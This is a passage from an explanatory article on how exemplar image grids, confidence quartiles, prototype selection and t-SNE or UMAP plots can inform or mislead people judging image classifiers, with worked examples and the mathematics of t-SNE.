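# Example displays and t-SNE plots as explanations of image classifiers: what they show and what they hide

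## How image classifiers are shown to people through examples and maps

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers in use are neural networks. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside such a network, and nobody can tell by reading them how it will label a new photograph, so people who want to judge a classifier often look at what it does with images. They commonly use two kinds of display. An exemplar display is a small set of real images with the labels the classifier gave them, often sorted by the score it gave each label. An embedding plot is a two-dimensional map, usually made with a method called t-SNE or its relative UMAP. Each point is one image, and images that the network represents in similar ways tend to lie close together.

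*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classes both example displays and t-SNE plots as explanations by exemplar, which it calls highly intuitive. They are intuitive in the sense that anyone can look at pictures, but whether the viewer forms a true belief about the classifier depends partly on which stage of the classifier's work the display shows.

### From photograph to label

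Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, built a classifier that decides whether a photograph has to do with baseball. A computer represents a photograph as a grid of pixels, each of them three numbers for red, green and blue. The classifier puts these pixels through a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the picture in many successive layers. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures of all kinds. The researchers removed its last ten layers, and the shortened network produced a list of 4,096 numbers for each photograph.

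That list is the feature vector. Its individual numbers mean little to a person, but they are the only input to the rest of the classifier. Here the rest was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each output a label. The forest then outputs the most common label. Glasgow and colleagues trained only the forest on their own 9,023 photographs, of which 4,750 showed baseball and most of the others showed different sports. The classifier labelled over 90% of images correctly.

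Wan and colleagues write the general scheme as ŷ = g(f(x)), where the feature extractor f turns the image x into a feature vector and the "head" g turns that vector into a predicted label ŷ. Newer systems, such as Meta's image network DINOv3, still fit this scheme. In the tests that *DINOv3* (2025) reports, the network takes an image of 512 by 512 pixels as 1,024 small patches and condenses them into one feature vector. The head is a linear classifier, which for each label multiplies every number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. The largest DINOv3 network gives 4,096 numbers per image, and *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes chest X-ray classifiers that leave those numbers unchanged and train only a small head. For linear heads on smaller DINOv3 networks, *CanViT* (2026) gives accuracies on the thousand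 categories of the standard ImageNet test, from 81.4% for the smallest network to 87.4% for the much larger ViT-L.

An exemplar display shows the output of the head, g, while an embedding plot usually shows its input, which is the output of f. The method that draws the plot has no access to g, so two images can lie side by side on the map even when g assigns them different labels.

### Confidence, calibration and quartiles

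The head of a neural network produces one raw score per label, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function is the usual way to turn these scores into something like probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it as raising e to the power of each raw score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "truck" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence is the largest value, 0.67.

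This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that "cat" is right 67% of the time. Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which a well-calibrated classifier gets 80 right. Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The best possible value is 0.

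A confidence score of 0.9 under a thumbnail has no fixed meaning, so viewers need to know how often that classifier is right at 0.9 on similar images. Guo and colleagues (2017) compared a 110-layer network with a 5-layer design from 1998 on the same set of small pictures. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deeper one was more accurate but had confidence well above its accuracy. Some recent networks don't show this overconfidence, though many people still treat it as a general rule. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer networks tend to be underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an error of only 0.038. The pattern was different on four sets of biomedical images, where convolutional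 networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation.

A display that sorts by confidence quartile avoids part of this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The designer ranks all the images by confidence and cuts the ranking into four equal groups. If a classifier's scores are all too high but in the right order, the groups are the same as they would be with calibrated scores. A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and have arbitrary quartiles, as when it is right on 85% of images and gives every image a confidence of 0.85.

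Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe the ideal order, in which every correct prediction ranks above every error. At 85% accuracy, all the errors would then fall in the lowest-ranked quarter of images, and three in five images there would have the wrong label. In real classifiers, some errors score higher than some correct predictions. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the common remedies for poor calibration do little to fix this because they rescale the scores but rarely reorder them. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) is in some tension with this argument. It covers 523 ImageNet classifiers and reports that temperature scaling, the simplest of those remedies, mostly improves the order as well.

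Temperature scaling divides all raw scores by the same number before the softmax step. It never changes which label comes first for an image, but it can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has raw scores of 3, 2.5 and −5, and another has 3, 1.5 and 1.5. Their confidences are 0.62 and 0.69. Dividing the scores by 3 changes the confidences to 0.52 and 0.45, which reverses the images' order. A quartile display made before recalibration may therefore differ somewhat from one made after it, and the designer should state which scores the display uses.

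### What the viewer sees

The quartile version of the exemplar display has four rows of thumbnails, one per quartile, ordered from highest to lowest confidence. Each thumbnail shows the predicted label, often the confidence, and sometimes the true label. The designer chooses which few images represent the thousands in each quartile, and that choice strongly affects the viewer's impression of the classifier.

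Published displays vary in format. The grids in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) take one class at a time, such as socks, mugs or hammers, and separate the images that a network labelled correctly from those it got wrong, showing the images with the highest and lowest confidence in each group. They leave out the middle of the confidence range, which a quartile display would include. *BI-LAVA* (2023), a tool for labelling biological images, has a gallery with separate tabs for mislabelled, high-confidence and low-confidence images, next to a map of the whole collection. A user who finds a confident mistake in the gallery can click on it and inspect its neighbourhood for similar mistakes.

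The map comes in two forms. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reproduces one that shows every image as a thumbnail at its position on the map, so a viewer can see what kind of picture fills each region. Because thumbnails overlap, most researchers draw large collections as dots instead, with a colour for each class. Hoyt and Owen (2021) did this in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* for two collections of small pictures, one of animals and vehicles and one of clothing. Their maps show coloured clusters, some separate and some touching, with stray dots of one colour inside a cluster of another.

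To make such a map, a researcher runs every image through the network and saves the feature vector from one chosen layer. Researchers often compress the vectors with a standard method first; Hoyt and Owen cut nearly all of theirs to 50 numbers each. The mapping method then finds which images have the nearest vectors to each image and how near they are. In t-SNE, a setting called perplexity fixes roughly how many neighbours count. The method puts one point per image on the plane and moves the points in many small steps, pulling neighbours together and pushing other pairs apart, until further moves bring little improvement. UMAP also builds its map from nearest neighbours. The methods place the points without using labels, and the researcher colours them afterwards. The axes have no meaning, and since t-SNE involves some randomness, a second run can put the same cluster of points somewhere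 else.

The groups visible on a map can depend on which layer it shows. In Hoyt and Owen's clothing pictures, bags formed two separate clusters on maps of the early layers, one of bags with a handle or strap standing well clear of the body and one of clutches and satchels. The clusters touched about halfway through the network and appeared to have merged near the end. Training had not rewarded the network for telling the two kinds apart. Someone who saw only the last map would have wrongly concluded that the network never separated them.

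The term "nearest neighbours" needs the same care. Glasgow and colleagues showed people the four images closest to a given image on the two-dimensional plot. The thumbnail survey shows the six training images whose last-layer feature vectors are closest to that of a test image. The two methods can pick different images because a two-dimensional plot cannot preserve all the distances between feature vectors with many more dimensions.

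### Four questions about a classifier

A viewer of either display may want to know which label the classifier will give a particular image, how accurate it is overall, where it fails, or which features of an image it relies on. People easily confuse these questions, and a display that helps answer one can be useless for another.

To predict how a classifier will label an image, a viewer needs to see similar images and the labels it gave them. A faithful map provides these by placing similar images near each other. A quartile grid shows them only by chance, because it groups images by confidence rather than similarity. A grid of 20 pictures also cannot show even one image for each of ImageNet's thousand labels.

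Overall accuracy is measured by counting correct answers over a large, representative set of labelled images, and neither example displays nor maps provide that count. Glasgow and colleagues chose each block of 20 images in their experiment so that the classifier was right on 14. Anyone who took a block for a fair sample would have put the accuracy at 70% instead of over 90%, and could not have discovered the mistake from the pictures. Hoyt and Owen's final map of the animal and vehicle pictures separates the ten classes very well, but readers need the accompanying table of true against predicted labels to find the number of errors. The correct predictions in that table add up to 9,359 out of 10,000.

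Both displays are better suited to finding failures, though they find different ones. The bottom quartile by confidence is a sensible place to look for hard images, but it will not contain the confident mistakes. In that same table, 88 of 1,000 cats were classified as dogs. On the final map, some of the cats lay at one end of the dog cluster, and when Hoyt and Owen inspected them, they found errors made with high confidence. A map with true labels can bring such errors together. Neither display helps with images that nobody collected. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues point out this limit for t-SNE and UMAP plots in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, since these plots contain only existing data points.

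The features a classifier relies on are the hardest thing to learn from either display. Suppose every confident "hammer" in a grid has a wooden handle and lies on a workbench. The classifier may be using the handle, the bench, both, or the shape of the steel head, and the grid would look the same in each case. Wan and colleagues distinguish association, which is observing what goes together, from intervention, which is changing something and recording the effect. Looking at existing images is association. A viewer can form a good guess this way, but testing it means changing the bench and leaving the hammer alone. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes software that runs this kind of test automatically by generating images from written descriptions and comparing the classifier's confidence scores.

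### How evidence bears on the questions

Some of what researchers know about these displays is theoretical. Sampling arithmetic can show how often a random selection of a given size will miss an existing error, and theorems about t-SNE can show under what conditions groups in the data must appear as groups on the map. These results apply to any viewer as long as their assumptions hold, but they don't show what a viewer will conclude.

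Measurements on real networks show whether the assumptions roughly hold, but only for the networks and images measured. Hekler and colleagues found different figures for ImageNet and biomedical images, so a figure from one may not apply to the other.

Only experiments with people can show whether viewers draw correct conclusions, and each experiment bears mainly on the task it set. Glasgow and colleagues had 149 people predict the classifier's label for 60 images, some of them with the help of map neighbours. Because of how the researchers chose the images, the study could not also test how well people judge the classifier's overall accuracy. The user study in *In Automation We Trust* (2020) compared seven conditions, including no information about the classifier's uncertainty, a confidence score alone, and a t-SNE map. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*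 (2020) tested heatmaps laid over the image instead, and found that they helped participants learn some of the features that the classifier is sensitive to. A person can know such a feature and still fail to predict the next label, so success on one of these tasks is weak evidence of success on the others.

Reports from use describe what someone noticed while working with a display, such as the two kinds of bag that Hoyt and Owen noticed. A report like this proves that the display can lead to a discovery, and it is most convincing when the observers went back to the images to check what they saw, as Hoyt and Owen did. These reports don't show how often displays lead to discoveries, because people who looked at a map and saw nothing, or saw a pattern that turned out to be an accident of the method, seldom write it up.

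## What a selection of examples can and cannot show

The simplest way to choose images for an exemplar display is to draw them at random, either from the whole collection or separately within each confidence quartile. Designers can also pick typical and untypical images, or generate new images that the classifier scores at a chosen confidence.

### Random draws and quartile grids

Chance affects which images appear in a grid. For example, suppose a classifier labels 10,000 test images and gets 500 wrong, and the designer shows four random images from each confidence quartile.

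| Confidence quartile | Errors (invented) | Error rate | Chance that four random images include an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 400 | 16% | 50% |
| Second lowest | 70 | 2.8% | 11% |
| Second highest | 20 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Highest | 10 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

A random image from the lowest quartile has a 0.84 chance of being classified correctly, so the row of four meant to show difficult images has a 0.84⁴, or about 0.50, chance of containing no mistakes. For the highest quartile, that chance is 0.996⁴, or about 0.984, so the row has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one mistake.

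Multiplying the four rows' probabilities of having no errors gives a 42% chance that the whole grid has none. Sixteen images from the unsorted collection would have no errors 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶), so sorting by quartile barely raises the chance of showing a mistake. Both grids contain 0.8 errors on average. The sorted grid does show how confident the classifier was in any mistake that appears. Taking more images from the lowest quartile makes mistakes more likely to appear, and 16 images from that quartile would contain no errors only 6% of the time.

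A row of correct labels is also weak evidence that the error rate is low. A classifier that got 53% of such images wrong would still label four in a row correctly 5% of the time, and one that got 17% wrong would label 16 in a row correctly about as often. A viewer would need to look at about 650 of the 2,500 images in the highest quartile to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of its ten errors.

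If the images have true labels, the designer can look up the errors and show them. *BI-LAVA* does this in its tab of mislabelled images, and uses the term "unknown unknowns" for mistakes made with high confidence. In the invented example, someone could inspect all ten confident errors in a minute. But a gallery of errors looks equally bad whether the classifier is right 95% or 50% of the time.

Small subgroups are even easier to miss. Suppose photographs taken at night make up 2% of the collection. A random sample of 16 images would include none of them 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶), and two or more only 4% of the time. A viewer who sees a single night photograph with the wrong label can't tell whether the error is part of a pattern. Sorting doesn't necessarily help either. If all the night photographs fell in the lowest quartile, they would make up 8% of it, and a row of four random images from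 that quartile would still include none of them 72% of the time.

Some displays show the highest-scoring images instead of a random sample. The software in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* can score every image in ImageNet for one label and return the 15 with the highest confidence. Its documentation calls these a good approximation of the classifier's behaviour, but this overstates what they show, because the highest-scoring images may all be of one kind. They work better as a starting point for experiments, and the software also uses them that way.

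### Miscalibration and the quartile cut points

A confidence quartile shows where an image ranks within one collection, not how likely the classifier is to be right about it. In the invented example, the classifier is right on 84% of the lowest quartile, which many viewers would not expect from a row marked "lowest confidence". The rank also depends on the other images, so a photograph with a confidence of 0.95 can fall in the lowest quartile of an easy collection and the highest quartile of a hard one.

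Overconfidence makes the printed scores harder to use. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier has only two labels, and its confidence quartiles are divided at 0.60, 0.90 and 0.97 (again invented). Multiplying all its raw scores by three makes it overconfident without changing any predicted label or the order of the images. The cut points move to 0.77, 0.999 and 0.99997. Rounded to two decimals, every confidence in the upper half of the collection is now 1.00, so the top two rows of the grid show the same scores even if one row has twice the error rate of the other. With more than two labels, the order of the images can also change.

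Underconfidence has the opposite effect. Halving the original raw scores lowers the cut points to 0.55, 0.75 and 0.85, and viewers may distrust predictions that are nearly always right. This case is realistic, since Hekler and colleagues found that recent ImageNet classifiers tend to be underconfident. They also report that the more accurate of these classifiers are often worse calibrated, and suggest that cautious scores may be preferable in medicine. The designer of a quartile grid can prevent both misreadings by printing each quartile's measured accuracy beside its row, which requires true labels but no recalibration.

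The split of 400, 70, 20 and 10 errors in the invented example also depends on confidence ranking the images fairly well. *Prediction Scores as a Window into Classifier Behavior* (2017) plots the scores of three simple classifiers on handwritten digits. One, a naive Bayes classifier, makes many errors at high scores, so its upper quartiles would contain far more errors than in the example. Another, a nearest-neighbour classifier, lets the k most similar training images vote. A label can receive from 0 to k votes, so the scores form k + 1 peaks. With five voters there are six possible scores, so thousands of images can tie, and the cut between two quartiles may separate images with the same score.

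Images can be grouped into bins with fixed limits, such as 0.75 to 1, instead of quartiles. Fixed bins show how the scores are distributed, which quartiles hide, and a very overconfident classifier would put nearly all its images in the top bin. Unlike quartiles, fixed bins can be empty. *Diagnosing Ensemble Few-Shot Classifiers* (2022) used four confidence bins and had to find a way to draw the empty ones.

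Whatever the format, the cut points and error rates come from one test set. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that most research has long tested calibration on images from the same source as those used for tuning. It examines what happens when the source changes, using 420 classifiers, some trained from scratch and others from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad collections). It also cites evidence that some methods for improving calibration during training lead to worse calibration once the classifier is recalibrated. A hospital that receives a quartile grid made with another hospital's scans should therefore make a new one with its own scans before relying on the scores.

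### Prototypes and criticisms

A random selection of images can miss rare ones. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed MMD-critic, a method that deliberately selects two sets of images: prototypes, which are typical images that together resemble the whole collection, and criticisms, which are images that the prototypes represent badly. In slides on the method, Kim and colleagues justify including criticisms on the grounds that people tend to over-generalise from typical cases.

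The method needs a measure of how similar two images are, called a kernel. A common choice is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the two feature vectors and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The kernel is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. MMD-critic then chooses prototypes that make the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) as small as possible:

MMD² = A − 2B + C

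A is the average similarity between two images in the collection, B between an image and a prototype, and C between two prototypes. All three averages include pairs of an image with itself. A is fixed, so the method looks for prototypes that are similar to many images (a large B) but not to one another (a small C).

In an invented set of 100 photographs of one breed of dog, 45 are on grass, 45 on a beach and 10 in snow. The similarity between two photographs is 1 if they share a setting and 0 otherwise, so A is 0.415. Two grass prototypes give an MMD² of 0.515, and one grass and one snow prototype give 0.365. One grass and one beach prototype give 0.015, the lowest value, so the method picks them.

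To find criticisms, the method computes a "witness function" for each image: its average similarity to the collection minus its average similarity to the prototypes. With the grass and beach prototypes, the value is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 for grass and beach photographs and 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 for snow photographs. The method selects images whose values are far from zero, with an added term that rewards differences among the criticisms. In this example, the first criticism is a dog in snow. Slides by Jitkrittum (2017), also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, reproduce the results on real photographs of two dog breeds from ImageNet, where the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

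Trying every possible set of prototypes would take too long, so MMD-critic starts with none and repeatedly adds the image that improves the score most. Under certain conditions, this greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. One set of sufficient conditions limits the similarity between any two different images to 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of an image's similarity to itself, where n is the number of images. For 1,000 images, that is about one billionth. A kernel that met this limit would treat nearly all images as unrelated. Jitkrittum asks what happens when n is very large, and Kim and colleagues named weaker conditions as a subject for further work. In ordinary use, the greedy search is better seen as a sensible shortcut without a guarantee.

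Researchers still use the method. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) uses it to find typical images of a class, and *TraNCE* (2025) uses it to choose image regions that illustrate a concept such as an eye or a mouth. But it is limited as a way of judging a classifier, because its formula doesn't use predicted labels or confidence. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) observes that most methods select prototypes without using the model, so the result is an overview of the data. A designer can include the classifier by using its feature vectors and grouping the images by predicted label. Even then, a criticism is an unusual image, not necessarily one the classifier gets wrong. The classifier may label the dog in costume correctly and mislabel an ordinary dog on grass.

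In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) proposed choosing examples directly from the classifier's decisions. They alter each image in up to ten tiny steps, each chosen to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. Images still classified correctly after ten steps become prototypes, and those misclassified after one step become criticisms. Crowdworkers correctly matched new images to classes somewhat more often with these examples than with MMD-critic's. Stock and Cisse also used the examples to look for racial bias.

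Including criticisms can reveal a subgroup that makes up 2% of the collection and that a random draw would usually miss, provided its feature vectors lie apart from the rest. However, the display then no longer reflects how common anything is. With three prototypes and three criticisms, half the pictures are unusual, and a viewer who doesn't know the selection rule may conclude that half the collection is unusual.

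### Images generated at a chosen confidence

A test set may contain no image that triggers a particular mistake. *BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore generates images that the classifier labels with whatever confidence the user specifies. Because these images are new, they are not strictly an exemplar display, though people read them in much the same way.

The user supplies a target, such as a confidence of 1 that a scene contains one sphere, and a source of plausible images. For CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, the source is a program that places the objects and draws the scene. For MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the source is a generative network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture.

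Hardly any image has exactly the target confidence, so Bayes-TrEx accepts near misses. It gives each image x the weight

p(x) × exp(−(f(x) − t)² / 2σ²)

where p(x) is how likely the source is to produce the image, f(x) is the classifier's confidence in the chosen label, t is the target, and σ is 0.05. If the target is 1, an image with a confidence of 0.95 gets 61% of the weight of an equally plausible image at 1, and an image at 0.80 gets only 0.03%. The factor p(x) matters because tampering with pixels can produce almost any confidence in a picture that nobody would ever meet.

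The software then moves from image to image. For CLEVR, it makes a small random change to the current scene, such as shifting an object, and compares the weights before and after. It tends to accept changes that raise the weight and reject those that lower it a lot. Over a long run, images therefore appear roughly in proportion to their weights. Booth and colleagues stopped after 500 scenes for CLEVR and 2,000 pictures for the other collections. They chose these limits based on experience and the amount of computing required, because they had no reliable test of when a run is long enough.

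To find confident mistakes, the researchers removed a class of object, such as spheres, from the source of the scenes, so that any confident answer of "one sphere" had to be wrong. The classifier was 97.1% confident that one scene of cubes and cylinders contained one sphere. A heatmap highlighted a small red cylinder, and when the researchers removed it, the confidence fell to 0.1%. Changing one object and measuring the effect gives much stronger evidence than the picture alone. The method also produced scenes without cylinders that the classifier confidently labeled as having two, a mistake that never occurred among 15,000 test images.

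Booth and colleagues then looked for confident mistakes in the ordinary test sets, using a confidence threshold of 85%. They found 84 among the 10,000 MNIST images. After relabelling these by hand, they judged that 60 had the wrong label in the collection and only 24 were mistakes by the classifier. For Fashion-MNIST, they relabelled 93 of the 802 confident mistakes and judged that 42 had the wrong label. A confident "error" in a grid may therefore be a correct prediction next to a wrong label. Stock and Cisse found a related problem in ImageNet, where each photograph has one official label even if it shows several things. They showed each image that a classifier had got wrong to five crowdworkers and asked whether the predicted label was relevant. Counting a prediction as correct when at least four agreed reduced the error rate of one network, ResNet-101, from 22.69% to 9.47%. The rate could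 only fall, because they rechecked only the supposed errors. Even so, designers of error galleries should check the labels first.

Generated images can also mislead, because what a search finds depends on the generator. Booth and colleagues searched for images that a classifier rated equally likely to be either of two digits. With a generator that makes blurry pictures, they found such images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits, while the test set contained them for only 10. With a sharper generator, they rarely found any. To see why, they deliberately trained a second classifier to give ambiguous predictions, and the search with the sharper generator then worked for all ten pairs they tried. They concluded that the original classifier rarely gives ambiguous predictions for sharp, realistic digits. Many of the ambiguous images from the first search may therefore depend on a blur that real handwriting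 lacks.

Booth and colleagues also compared two classifiers that were trained on photographs of house numbers and then tested on MNIST digits. The one that had been adapted to MNIST was more accurate overall (71% versus 61%) but less accurate on generated images classified with high confidence (72% versus 80%), which they interpret as overconfidence. However, they labelled only ten images per digit for each classifier, and two equally accurate classifiers would show a gap this large nearly one time in five. The result is a reason to check the adapted classifier's calibration before using it, but it is not enough to establish that the classifier is worse.

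A generated mistake shows that the classifier can fail on images from the chosen source, but not how often it does. The method has so far worked only with simple scenes and small pictures. Booth and colleagues also warn that users who find no bad examples may come to trust the classifier too much.

### Samples and exemplars

A larger or better-chosen selection can solve the problem of missing images, but the viewer still has to work out what each image is an example of. In *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* (2024), the philosopher Sara Mann examines this problem using Catherine Elgin's theory of how examples work. A photograph of a robin has many features, such as a red breast, a certain pose and a branch in the background. To learn from it why a classifier labels images "robin", the viewer must know which of these features the photograph is meant to illustrate, and whether it represents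 all the images with that label, the typical ones, or only a few.

Mann calls an example a "sample" if it leaves the relevant feature unclear, and an "exemplar" if its maker has chosen or designed it to make that feature plain. (An "exemplar display" in the ordinary sense may therefore consist entirely of samples.) She compares a cluttered photograph of a bird with a drawing in a field guide, which leaves out the clutter and points to the markings that matter. The difference is one of degree, and additional information can turn one into the other. Mann classes prototypes and MMD-critic's selections as samples. They fairly clearly stand for typical members of a class, but viewers will assume that the bird matters when the classifier may be responding to a watermark or the background. In a simpler case from Poché and colleagues, two similar examples are both red and round, and a person may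 think colour matters when the model uses shape.

A quartile grid meets one of Mann's two requirements better than the other. If the designer states that each row is a random draw from its quartile, the viewer knows exactly which group each thumbnail represents, unlike in a hand-picked gallery. The rows also contrast high and low confidence. But the grid doesn't show which visible difference between the rows affects the classifier.

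*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) contains a real example of the mistake this invites. It shows MMD-critic's selection of planes from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. The criticisms are planes on a white background or with an unusual shape, and the survey concludes that the sky background is important for the plane. The pictures suggest that most planes in the collection are in the sky, but they can't show that a classifier uses the sky, because background and shape vary together and the selection method doesn't require a classifier. Sorting the same planes by a classifier's confidence would involve a classifier, but background and shape would still vary together, like the hammers and the workbench in the earlier example.

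Mann's argument concerns only understanding why a classifier assigns images to a class. A sample can still show someone whether the classifier ever confuses two labels. XAITK's *XAI Discovery Platform*, a tool for browsing a classifier's images, has a similarly limited aim. It helps users find consistent errors that need explaining, but offers no explanations itself. Mann also concedes that samples may work well enough in many cases, and her argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often viewers misread them.

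Mann prefers feature visualisation, which generates images that activate some part of the network as strongly as possible and so contain fewer irrelevant features. Poché and colleagues favour real images, because they are plausible by definition and don't rely on a second model to explain the first. Mann admits that the generated images can be surreal, and that making them look natural reintroduces irrelevant features.

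Mann considers the objection that a designer can't highlight the relevant feature without already knowing what it is. This objection applies directly to grids. She replies that a suitable procedure can uncover the feature first, and that the resulting images can then explain it to others. Editing images, as in the hammer example, is one such procedure. If replacing the sky behind a plane with white makes the classifier much less confident, the two versions, shown side by side with their scores, come close to an exemplar for the background.

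## How t-SNE makes a plot, and what theorems say about reading it

An embedding plot can show the whole collection, most of which an exemplar display leaves out, but it reduces each image's feature vector from perhaps 4,096 numbers to two coordinates. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 to make such plots. Mathematicians have since proved several theorems about what a reader can infer from a t-SNE plot.

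A made-up example with four photographs, two of cats and two of trucks, illustrates the algorithm. The squared distance between two photographs' feature vectors is 1 if both show cats or both show trucks, and 9 otherwise.

### From distances to neighbour probabilities

t-SNE begins by turning distances into probabilities. For each image i, it gives every other image j the probability

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

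where d is the distance between two feature vectors, σᵢ is a scale that belongs to image i, and the sum runs over all images except i. The top of the fraction is a weight that falls quickly with distance. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1, as in the softmax function. If σ² is 2, a cat gives a weight of e^(−1/4), or 0.78, to the other cat and e^(−9/4), or 0.11, to each truck. After the division, the other cat has a probability of 0.787 and each truck about 0.107.

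The perplexity setting determines the scale. The perplexity of an image's probabilities is 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. An image that divides its probability equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole map, and the software searches for the σ that gives each image that perplexity. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggested perplexities between 5 and 50. In the example, σ² = 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.95.

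Every image has its own σ, so an image in a crowded region and an isolated one have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. If all the distances in a collection double, every σ doubles too and the probabilities stay the same, so the plot can't show how large the distances were.

The probabilities p(j|i) and p(i|j) can differ, so t-SNE combines them into one value per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of images. These values add up to 1 when each pair is counted twice, once in each direction. In the example, pᵢⱼ is 0.197 for two photographs of the same kind and 0.027 for a cat and a truck.

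### From probabilities to positions

The positions on the plot also define a probability for each pair:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + r(i,j)²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + r(k,l)²)⁻¹

Here r is the distance between two points on the plot, and the sum runs over all pairs. This weight has a "heavy tail", meaning it falls slowly with distance. At a distance of 3, it is 0.1, while exp(−r²) would be about 0.0001. A feature vector can have many others at a moderate distance from it, more than a plane has room to reproduce. The heavy tail compensates by letting t-SNE place moderately distant points far apart with little increase in the quantity it minimizes.

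t-SNE then looks for positions that make the q values match the p values. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all pairs of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), which is zero only for a perfect match. The sum treats the two kinds of mistake differently. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 (neighbours drawn too far apart) adds 0.23 to it. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 (strangers drawn too close) takes off 0.02, and does harm only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and less remains for the true neighbours.

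A plot of the four photographs can match the p values exactly. If both cats share one position and both trucks share another, 2.53 units away, the same-kind weight is 1 and the mixed weight is 1 / (1 + 2.53²), or 0.135. Dividing by the sum gives q values of 0.197 and 0.027, which equal the p values. The best possible plot of this collection therefore shows only two dots, each representing two photographs.

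In a real collection, the software has to search for good positions by gradient descent. It starts with points scattered over a small area, often at random, and moves each point i repeatedly by

h × Σⱼ (α pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) / (1 + r(i,j)²)

where yᵢ is the position of point i and h is the step size. For now, let α be 1. Two points whose p exceeds their q are too far apart and move together, and two points whose q exceeds their p move apart. Movement stops when these pulls and pushes balance for every point. Such a layout is called stationary. A collection can have many stationary layouts, and the starting positions affect which one the search reaches.

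During the first steps, the software sets α above 1. This setting, called early exaggeration, strengthens every pull so that neighbours gather into tight clumps that can still move past one another. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps, and van der Maaten's faster 2014 version used 12 for the first 250 (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017, *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*). After that, α returns to 1 and the clumps spread out.

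### How UMAP differs

*On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) counts UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in 2018, among the variants of this family. Like t-SNE, UMAP converts distances between images into weights and moves points on the plot until their weights match, but it computes both sets of weights differently. For each image, only a fixed number of nearest neighbours (15 by default) get nonzero weight. A neighbour at distance d gets exp(−(d − d₁)/σ), where d₁ is the distance to the nearest one. UMAP doesn't divide by a sum over all pairs, so one pair's weight on the plot doesn't reduce another's. Its objective scores every pair separately and directly penalizes placing non-neighbours close together. The usual UMAP software also starts from a rough layout of the neighbour graph, whereas the original t-SNE starts from random positions. The theorems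 below are about t-SNE, except those that cover every possible map. The evidence on UMAP is mostly experimental.

### When clusters in the data appear on the plot

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, gave the first proof that t-SNE can display clusters correctly. They count a plot as a full success if any two points from the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside it. They then prove that t-SNE achieves this with a probability of at least 99% over the random start, provided the data meet four conditions:

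- Within each cluster, the squared distances are nearly equal. None is below b/(1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b. The number b can differ between clusters, and γ measures how unequal the distances are.
- The squared distance between points in different clusters is at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger b.
- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points.
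- The number of clusters, k, is far smaller than the fifth root of n.

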